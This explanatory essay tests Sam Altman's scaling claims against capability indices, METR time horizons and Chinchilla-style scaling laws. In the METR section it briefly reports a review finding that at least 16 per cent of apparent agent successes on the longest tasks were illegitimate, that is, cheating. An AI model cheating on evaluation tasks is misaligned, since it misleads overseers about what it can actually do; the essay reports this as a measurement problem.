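# Testing the scaling claims in Sam Altman's "Three Observations"

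## What the essay claims and how each claim can be tested

*Three Observations* (2025) is a short essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He published it on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Altman means a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, and most of the text concerns what such systems might do to work, prices and the distribution of power. Near the beginning he sets out three claims about the economics of AI:

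1. A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".
2. The cost of using "a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months".
3. "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature."

The idea behind the first claim predates *Three Observations*. Altman had written that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" in a September 2024 essay, which Lockwood quotes in *The Intelligence Age*. The idea also spread quickly. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, from the same month as *Three Observations*, Microsoft's chief executive reasons that if "intelligence is log of compute", then whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner, and he credits the formula to "Sam and others".

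On the day the essay appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion and had pledged, with partners, to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a cheap and capable model, had just shaken technology shares, and The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* read the essay partly as an attempt to calm investors. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, thought it read like a corporate post despite looking like a personal one. Altman was raising money on the strength of claims like these, which is a fair reason to want figures from outside the company, though it doesn't affect whether the claims are true.

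### The further claims inside the three

Altman makes further claims alongside each observation. He adds to the first that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws that predict these gains are "accurate over many orders of magnitude". A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the computing used to train it.

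He adds to the second observation that "lower prices lead to much more use". As an example, he says the price per token fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. That is a factor of about 1.6 a year, so Moore's law takes five years to produce the tenfold change he claims for AI prices every year.

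Altman writes that, as a consequence of the third observation, "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future." This is an inference from the observations rather than something anyone has observed.

The 150-fold price drop is the only data point in the essay. If the prices are right, that drop is much steeper than the tenfold yearly fall it is meant to illustrate, since even spread over a full eighteen months it comes to about 28-fold a year.

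### Compute, tokens and logarithms

Altman uses "resources" to mean mainly training compute, data and inference compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The developer pays for it once per model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task, so its cost recurs with every use. A user can often get a better answer by letting the model work for longer.

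A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers measure training data in tokens and also charge for model use by the token, normally at one price per million input tokens and a higher price per million output tokens.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and a base-10 logarithm counts orders of magnitude. The logarithm of 10 is 1, of 1,000 is 3, and of 1,000,000 is 6. Multiplying any number by ten adds one to its logarithm. If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, going from $1 million to $10 million buys the same gain as going from $10 million to $100 million, though the first step costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million.

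In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each model took around 70 times as much as the one before. The logarithms are 21.6, 23.5 and 25.3, so the two steps are nearly equal (1.9 and 1.8). If Altman's first observation is right, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should have been about the same size as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people who used all three would say that sounds right, but testing it requires a scale for measuring the jumps.

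Charts in this field usually have at least one logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. These axes are easy to misread. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed accuracy on hard school-competition mathematics rising in a straight line as compute increased. The compute axis was logarithmic, so, as Forethought points out, each equal gain in accuracy takes exponentially more compute. Optimists and pessimists about scaling can agree on every point in such a chart and still disagree about whether it is good news.

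The third observation depends on the difference between three kinds of growth. At each step, linear growth adds the same amount, exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, and super-exponential growth multiplies by a larger factor than before. In the invented examples below, all three go from 1 to 10 in the first step and then diverge.

| Steps of capability | Linear (add 9) | Exponential (times 10) | Its logarithm | Super-exponential (times 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000) | Its logarithm |
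|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 28 | 1,000 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 4 | 37 | 10,000 | 4 | 10,000,000,000 | 10 |

On an ordinary chart, the exponential and super-exponential columns both rise so steeply that they look alike. Plotting their logarithms shows the difference. The logarithm of the exponential column rises in a straight line (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), while that of the super-exponential column curves upward (0, 1, 3, 6, 10). Detecting the curve takes at least three data points, because any two lie on a straight line, and with noisy data even three or four will often be too few.

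The exponential column can also be read as the resources needed under the first observation, which implies that each further step of intelligence requires ten times as much as the one before.

### Three statements that data could contradict

**Resources and capability.** One test is to score a set of models on a single scale of capability and plot the scores against the resources used for each model, with resources on a logarithmic axis. If Altman is right, the points will lie close to a straight line, with the same rise for every tenfold increase in resources. A curve that flattens at the top would count against him, because each tenfold increase would add less capability than the last. A curve that steepens would also contradict the logarithm, because capability would be growing faster than he claims. Scattered points with no clear line would count against his claim that the gains are "predictable".

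To test the first observation, the horizontal axis has to show resources. Many well-known charts show the release date instead. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist whom Altman thanks for reviewing drafts of the essay, points out in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) that compute, staff, data and investment have all been growing rapidly at once, so a trend over time reflects all of them. Better methods also arrive every year and give the same capability for less compute (this is usually called algorithmic progress), so a plot that doesn't account for them overstates the effect of compute. If resources grow exponentially over time and intelligence is their logarithm, intelligence should rise by a steady amount each year. Someone who reports "exponential progress in intelligence" as support for the first observation has therefore either contradicted it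 or switched scales.

No data could establish the claim about "arbitrary amounts of money", because nobody has spent arbitrary amounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that scaling laws are based on observation and that no mathematical principle guarantees they hold beyond the range of the data. One can still check whether the scaling line has bent anywhere in the range that developers have already covered.

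Whether the scaling laws are accurate is a separate question from how much improvement extra compute brings. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the relationship does hold over many orders of magnitude, but that halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another million times as much. That error is usually error at predicting the next word of a text. A formula can forecast it very well without showing how intelligence, measured some other way, responds to spending.

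**Price and time.** The essay claims that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every twelve months. The test is to choose a level, such as a score on a particular benchmark, and record the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches it at each date. On a logarithmic price axis, those prices should follow a straight line that drops one power of ten a year. The tester must decide beforehand how far from tenfold the rate can be. Allowing a factor of two either way gives a range from fivefold to twentyfold a year. Over three years, that range compounds to a fall of between 125-fold and 8,000-fold, against a predicted 1,000-fold, so the rates are much easier to distinguish in a long series of prices than in one dramatic year.

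A test of this claim should track the price of a fixed level of intelligence, because the price of the newest and best model may rise without contradicting the claim. In an interview with *The Times* from about the same week, quoted in the newsletter The AI Corner, Altman said that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold a year "once it's achieved". Windows on Theory makes the same qualification, that advancing the frontier is often costly but reaching a level for the second time is much cheaper than for the first.

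The claim that lower prices lead to "much more use" needs its own test, with data on quantities as well as prices. On a weak reading, use only has to grow a lot, while on a strong one it has to grow enough to raise total spending. If the price falls tenfold and people buy three times as many tokens, that is surely much more use, but total spending has dropped by 70 per cent. Spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Economists call this outcome Jevons' paradox, and Nadella invoked it when DeepSeek's model came out. Patel was doubtful, at least about his own use. He told Nadella that tokens were already so cheap that he was held back by how smart the models were. His reply suggests why it is hard to test whether lower prices "lead to" more use, since models became cheaper and better over the same years and a rise in use could come from either.

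**Value and capability.** If the observation is right, the logarithm of value plotted against capability should bend upward, as in the last column of the table. A straight line would mean that value grows only exponentially, and a downward bend would mean that it grows more slowly than that. Here too, time is the wrong axis, because the observation is about how much value each equal step of intelligence adds. So a company whose revenue grows faster every year doesn't confirm it. The result also depends heavily on the scale used for intelligence, since stretching or compressing the units can add or remove a bend.

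The argument about investment depends on this bend. Suppose each step of intelligence requires ten times the resources of the previous one. Value then keeps pace with spending if each step multiplies it by ten, but falls behind if each step multiplies it by only five. If the multiplier kept rising without limit, it would eventually pass ten, and each further tenfold increase in spending would then yield more value per dollar than the one before. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from a sceptical position. According to Forethought, he argues that quality scales very poorly with resources, but that it is "entirely possible" for financial returns to scale well anyway. This is a claim about what could happen, so evidence that returns do scale well has to come from elsewhere.

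### What the essay leaves undefined

Altman's claim that intelligence "equals the log of the resources" cannot be literally true, because a logarithm is a bare number and he gives no unit of intelligence. The sensible reading is that intelligence rises in proportion to the logarithm, with a slope and starting point estimated from data, but someone still has to choose the scale for intelligence. It is also unclear what counts as part of the model. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that better handling of context and retained reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test built from interactive puzzles. These changes also cut its output tokens to a sixth, without altering the model itself. Anyone scoring "the intelligence of an AI model" has to decide which of the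 two scores to use.

The resources have no common unit either. Developers measure compute in operations and data in tokens, so a tester cannot add the two and take the logarithm of the sum. The tester can convert everything to money or test each resource separately, and the two methods may give different answers.

"Cost" could mean the price the customer pays per token, the provider's cost of serving the model, or the total cost of completing a task. Altman's example uses price per token. Friar instead writes, "The right measure is the cost of a successful outcome", and includes time, retries, oversight and errors. Both were speaking officially for the same company, eighteen months apart. A tenfold fall in one measure does not establish how much the other has changed.

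The word "socioeconomic" suggests a much broader measure of value than OpenAI's revenue. It might include what customers save, what the whole economy gains, or benefits that nobody pays for directly, such as better health. Revenue is the easiest measure to find, but it is probably the furthest from what Altman meant.

The second observation is written in the present tense and doesn't specify the period it covers, though its example has dates. Altman was much more specific in July 2025, when he said that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" by more than a factor of ten a year for the last five years (Fortune, 2025). That compounds to a reduction of more than 100,000-fold since the middle of 2020. This is a far bolder claim than a tenfold fall in one good year, and it is easier to refute.

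### A charitable reading

The essay is a blog post for general readers, and Altman hedges it with "roughly", "about" and "it appears". He also makes the effects on society conditional: "If these three observations continue to hold true". A charitable reader would take the logarithm as a decent approximation over the range in which laboratories have worked, and "arbitrary amounts of money" as "a good deal more than anyone has spent yet". The same reader would take the tenfold yearly fall in the cost of using AI as a typical rate, faster for some levels of capability and slower for others. By super-exponential value, Altman may mean only that a system slightly better than some threshold can be worth vastly more than one slightly below it. His example fits this reading. He imagines a software agent with the abilities of a fairly junior engineer, then a thousand of them, then a million.

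This charitable reading suits some of the three claims better than others. If prices fell threefold a year instead of tenfold, the second observation would be wrong as stated, but its main point would hold, because threefold is still well above the 1.6-fold yearly improvement of Moore's law. The first observation can also be approximately right with a fair amount of scatter around the line. The third is much harder to loosen, because it gives only the shape of a relationship and no number. Softening "super-exponential" to "large" would produce a claim that hardly anyone would dispute, but it would no longer support Altman's conclusion about investment.

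## Choosing a scale for intelligence

Because *Three Observations* gives no scale for intelligence, its logarithm claim is neither true nor false as it stands. Knowing which of two models is better leaves open how much better it is, and anyone free to set the distances can set them so that the line comes out straight. Three lines of algebra show it:

1. Suppose a test score S grows as the square root of resources R, so S = √R.
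2. Relabel every score by the rule T = 2 log S.
3. Then T = 2 log √R = log R.

Models with resources of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 score 10, 100 and 1,000 on S. Each hundredfold increase in resources multiplies the score by ten, so the logarithm claim is false on S. The same models score 2, 4 and 6 on T, which ranks them in the same order. Each hundredfold increase adds two, so the claim is exactly true on T. Any score that keeps rising with resources can be made to fit the claim by converting each score back into the resources that produce it and taking the logarithm.

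Relabelling the intelligence scale cannot remove scatter, because two models with equal resources and different scores will still have different scores afterwards. A relabelling that straightens the plot against training compute may also bend the plot against inference compute, and Altman's formula requires both to be straight. His claim that the gains are predictable can therefore still be tested on any scale.

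Stretching the intelligence scale in any way does not affect the second observation, because finding the price of a given level only requires knowing which models reach it. It does affect the third, because a quantity such as revenue per point of capability can rise or fall depending on how points are assigned.

A fair test therefore needs a scale whose distances come from somewhere other than the plot under test.

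### Accuracy, log-odds, loss and votes

The simplest candidate is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes scores on a mock version of the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. GPT-4 (March 2023) got 1 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 7 per cent, o1 (December 2024) 73 per cent and GPT-5 (August 2025) 87 per cent, the last two at medium reasoning effort. The gains of 6, 66 and 14 percentage points probably differ so much because the test was too hard for the first two models and fairly easy for the last, rather than because progress sped up and then slowed. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, GPT-4 scored 92 per cent, which left later models almost no room to improve.

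The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty separates models well only when their ability is near that difficulty. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range of ability but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

A standard fix is to use the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). It has no ceiling, and a rise from 90 to 99 per cent is about equal on this scale to a rise from 50 to 92. The four AIME scores become −4.6, −2.6, 1.0 and 1.9, with gains of 2.0, 3.6 and 0.9. The gains are less lopsided, though the last is still only a quarter of the one before. The logit also magnifies small errors near 0 and 100 per cent. GPT-4's score of 1 per cent is rounded, so its true logit could be anywhere from −5.3 to −4.2. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's official answers are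 wrong, a perfect model scores only 95 per cent, or 2.9 on the logit scale, and its successors will seem to have stopped improving.

Both scales are affected by contamination in the tests they draw on, which happens when test questions or close copies end up in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests without copying any questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers.

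Prediction loss can be measured without an answer key. For each token in a text the model has not seen, the tester records the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a 10% probability would have a loss of 2.3, and at 20% the loss would be 1.6. Scaling laws predict this loss, and it improves smoothly. But it depends on the choice of text and on how each model splits text into tokens, so it works best for comparing models within one family.

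Arena ratings come from visitors to LMArena, who compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. A rating gap is thus a rescaled logit of the win rate, again with no maximum. The ratings reflect what voters like and are able to judge. If two models write proofs that few visitors can check, the win rate may stay near 50 per cent however large the real gap in ability is.

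### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to outlast any single benchmark. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict scores with

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

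where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Taking the logit of both sides leaves α(C − D), so the ECI extends the logit to many benchmarks at once and allows each its own difficulty and steepness. A computer adjusts all the Cs, Ds and αs until the predictions come as close as possible to the real scores. In the original paper these were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that sat both easy and hard tests link the two, much as a pupil who takes two exams helps an examiner compare them. Epoch AI has since raised the count to 41 benchmarks.

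The fit does not determine the units. Adding a constant to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Shifting or rescaling the units keeps a straight line straight, but a nonlinear change, such as squaring every capability, would spoil the fit to the S-curve.

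The S-curve determines the distances between ECI scores, and Ho and colleagues chose it largely for simplicity. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this claim is only as sound as the curve. The calculation doesn't use dates or compute, however, so a plot of the ECI against either need not have been a straight line.

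The index has other weaknesses. It treats capability as a single number, although Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one. Another LessWrong post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, replaces the single number with four skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 at its high setting in an earlier Epoch table and 147.1 in Epoch's September 2026 data, although GPT-5 scored 150 in both.

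### How METR builds the time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled professionals two hours, however long the model itself takes.

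Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of human time. The chance of success is σ(β(log H − log t)), where H is the horizon and t is the task's human time. This is the ECI's equation with log H as capability and log t as difficulty. METR publishes H in minutes or hours, and converting log H to H produces the exponential.

The time horizon is expressed in human time, so it has a meaning outside benchmarks, which ECI points lack. But long horizons are hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its expanded suite took people eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. In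 May, METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. Cheating also makes long horizons harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a review that judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on the longest tasks illegitimate.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which models did much worse. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom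 America, 2026).

Critics think the clean tasks are altogether misleading. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter and have grown more slowly. The claim about growth is the more damaging one, because horizons that were merely shorter by a constant factor would still grow at the same rate.

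### The same models on both scales

The table shows six models on both scales, with ECI values from Epoch AI and horizons from METR. The horizons are January figures, except for Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which METR corrected in March from about 14.5 hours. The other recent horizons don't include this correction, so they may be somewhat high.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 |
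|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 720 | 7.7 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out roughly half a year apart. The ECI rose by 8.2 points over the first interval and 5.0 over the second, so progress slowed on that scale. The horizon grew by 154 minutes and then by about 506, which means progress more than tripled when measured in minutes. Measured in doublings of the horizon, progress held steady, with gains of 1.8 and 1.75. The margins of error are far too wide to determine the true pace from three models, but the scales could disagree in this way even if the measurements were perfect.

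The longer series show the same contrast, with the best ECI score gaining a fixed number of points a year while METR's horizon multiplies several times over. Epoch finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The fitted rate is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The rise from o1-mini, at 136.6, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026, averages nearly 15 points a year. METR estimated in January that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024.

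Ho and colleagues measured how a model's time horizon varies with its capability. If C is capability on their raw scale, before Epoch's rescaling, the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58). This relationship accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and about 180 minutes for GPT-5 (C = 2.65).

Suppose the ECI follows the logarithm of resources, so that C = a + b log R. If the horizon is an exponential of C, then it is proportional to R raised to a fixed power, and a tenfold increase in resources multiplies the horizon instead of adding to it. Altman's first observation, that intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, would then hold for intelligence measured in ECI points but fail for intelligence measured in hours of human work.

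The number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon isn't fixed either. When Epoch launched the ECI, it estimated that one doubling corresponded to about 5 points. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives 5.1 points per doubling with METR's original tasks but 4.0 with the expanded suite, because the change in tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting curves, so an exponential curve on its chart would be a double exponential in minutes. It compares eight candidate curves on four measures. On three of the measures, including the ECI and the logged horizon, two straight lines fit best, with the steeper one for reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well,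 so the shape remains uncertain even on Epoch's chosen scale.

### Scores that depend on spending

So far each model has had one score. METR's July 2026 note on measuring agents starts instead from a curve, s(x), the score an agent reaches when the user spends x on the task in money, tokens or time. One number is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it keeps climbing, the score depends on how much the tester spent. The note cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from close to zero with one attempt to over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 per cent with a million.

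A tester can reduce the curve to a number in several ways:

- **Fixed budget.** Give every model the same x and compare scores. This is the usual method, and the budget can decide the result. The UK's AI Security Institute capped agents at 2.5 million tokens in one test because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.
- **Plateau.** Keep spending until the score stops improving. METR did this in its original horizon work, but some curves never level off.
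- **Fixed score.** Set a target and record the cheapest x that reaches it. No stretching of the vertical axis can affect the answer, though a model that misses the target at any price gets no value at all.

Where the curve does not flatten, METR suggests reporting its slope. The curve's shape again depends on the axes. In a log-linear relationship, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, as Altman's formula requires, whereas in a log-log relationship it multiplies the score by the same factor. METR also notes that equal gains in reliability can have very unequal value. Going from 95 to 100 per cent may matter far more than going from 40 to 45, and a scale that counts nines (one for 90 per cent, two for 99 per cent) reflects that better than accuracy does.

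METR has also tried a scale in dollars, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement, with the agent doing better on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models could spend up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This measure uses the entire curve, but METR is very uncertain about its estimate of the human cost, which is about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed.

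Scores also depend on the software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold. On the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with METR's old system to 78 with the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found the difference statistically significant for o3 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A rule for choosing

The tester should fix the scale, the harness and the budget per task before plotting anything against resources, and then report the result on at least two scales. The order matters because some scale always makes the line straight, and a tester who tries several will probably find one.

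The two scales should also be of different kinds. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon both rely on an S-curve and a logarithmic measure of distance, so agreement between them is weak evidence that progress itself is linear. The ECI and the horizon in hours are a more informative pair for testing the first observation. If the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of resources while the horizon in hours rises as a power of resources, the report should give both results and name the scale each time.

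## Testing the logarithm claim on training compute and data

Researchers have tested the first observation most thoroughly on prediction loss, which a laboratory can measure on hundreds of small models that differ only in size and data. The scaling laws that Altman's essay relies on come from such experiments. None of these laws is logarithmic, though they look logarithmic over a short enough range.

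### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They found that loss L falls with training compute C as

L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant that depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which takes off 11 per cent. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The formula has no lower limit, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero.

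"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, was close to this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was far too little text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

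L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data. Human text is partly unpredictable, so E is above zero.
- **A/N^α** is the penalty for a finite model. A sets its size and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the same kind of penalty for finite data.

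The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections), so C ≈ 6ND. At a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to see less text. Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and minimising the loss gives the best split, in which N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to

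L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β),

where K is a constant built from the others. If α and β are about equal, model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

DeepMind checked this with Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, over seven points more than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan to his fixed training schedule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work that attributes much of the disagreement to which parameters Kaplan's team counted.

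The formula was sound, but its published coefficients were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, which its other two methods supported. The original error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the errors arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The last three rows below are calculated from the coefficients.

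| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

### A power law with a floor

The next table applies the new fit to models that split their compute in the best way.

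| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above | Reducible loss | Minus its base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | | 0.488 | 0.31 |
| 10²² | 2.141 | 0.164 | 0.324 | 0.49 |
| 10²³ | 2.032 | 0.109 | 0.215 | 0.67 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.960 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.85 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.912 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 1.02 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.880 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 1.20 |

Each entry in the third column is a third smaller than the one before. If loss followed the logarithm of compute, the entries would all be the same, so on this scale, returns diminish faster than Altman claims.

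The difference is hard to see over a short range. A straight line from the loss at 10²³ FLOP to the loss at 10²⁵ differs from the curve by only 0.012 at 10²⁴, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01. Over the whole table, a straight line between the end points differs from the curve by 0.10 in the middle, more than the drop in loss from 10²³ to 10²⁴.

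A power law resembles a logarithm here because C^−γ equals e^(−γ ln C), which is close to 1 − γ ln C when γ ln C is small, with C measured as a multiple of the starting compute. The smaller the exponent γ, the wider the range of compute over which the two stay close. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, three successive tenfold increases in compute remove 10.9, 9.7 and 8.6 per cent of the starting loss, which would look like a logarithm on a noisy chart.

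The claim becomes exact in the last column. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line. If intelligence is defined as −log₁₀(L − E), each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.178. Any rising curve can be straightened by some relabelling, but this one could still fail, because a single value of E has to straighten the results of hundreds of training runs at once.

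Nobody can measure E directly, however, and the choice of estimate matters most for the largest models. The two sets of coefficients predict almost the same loss at 10²¹ FLOP, 2.30 and 2.31. At 10²⁶ they predict 1.79 and 1.88, and the lower figure is below the other fit's estimate of E. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the form of the scaling laws may itself be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

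### Benchmark scores against compute

A scaling law for loss does not establish one for capability, so the next test uses benchmark scores instead. Epoch AI ran many models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and plotted accuracy against estimated training compute. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives a rise of about 17 points, with much more noise.

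These slopes fit the logarithm claim, but they cover a short range. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest models with a compute estimate, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one and a half orders of magnitude above the point where GPQA scores begin to rise. A power law and a logarithm would be hard to tell apart over that range even with perfect data.

The scatter is large too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 33 per cent. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, used about a twentieth of that compute and scored 42 per cent. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 should have led by 16 points, but it trailed by 9.

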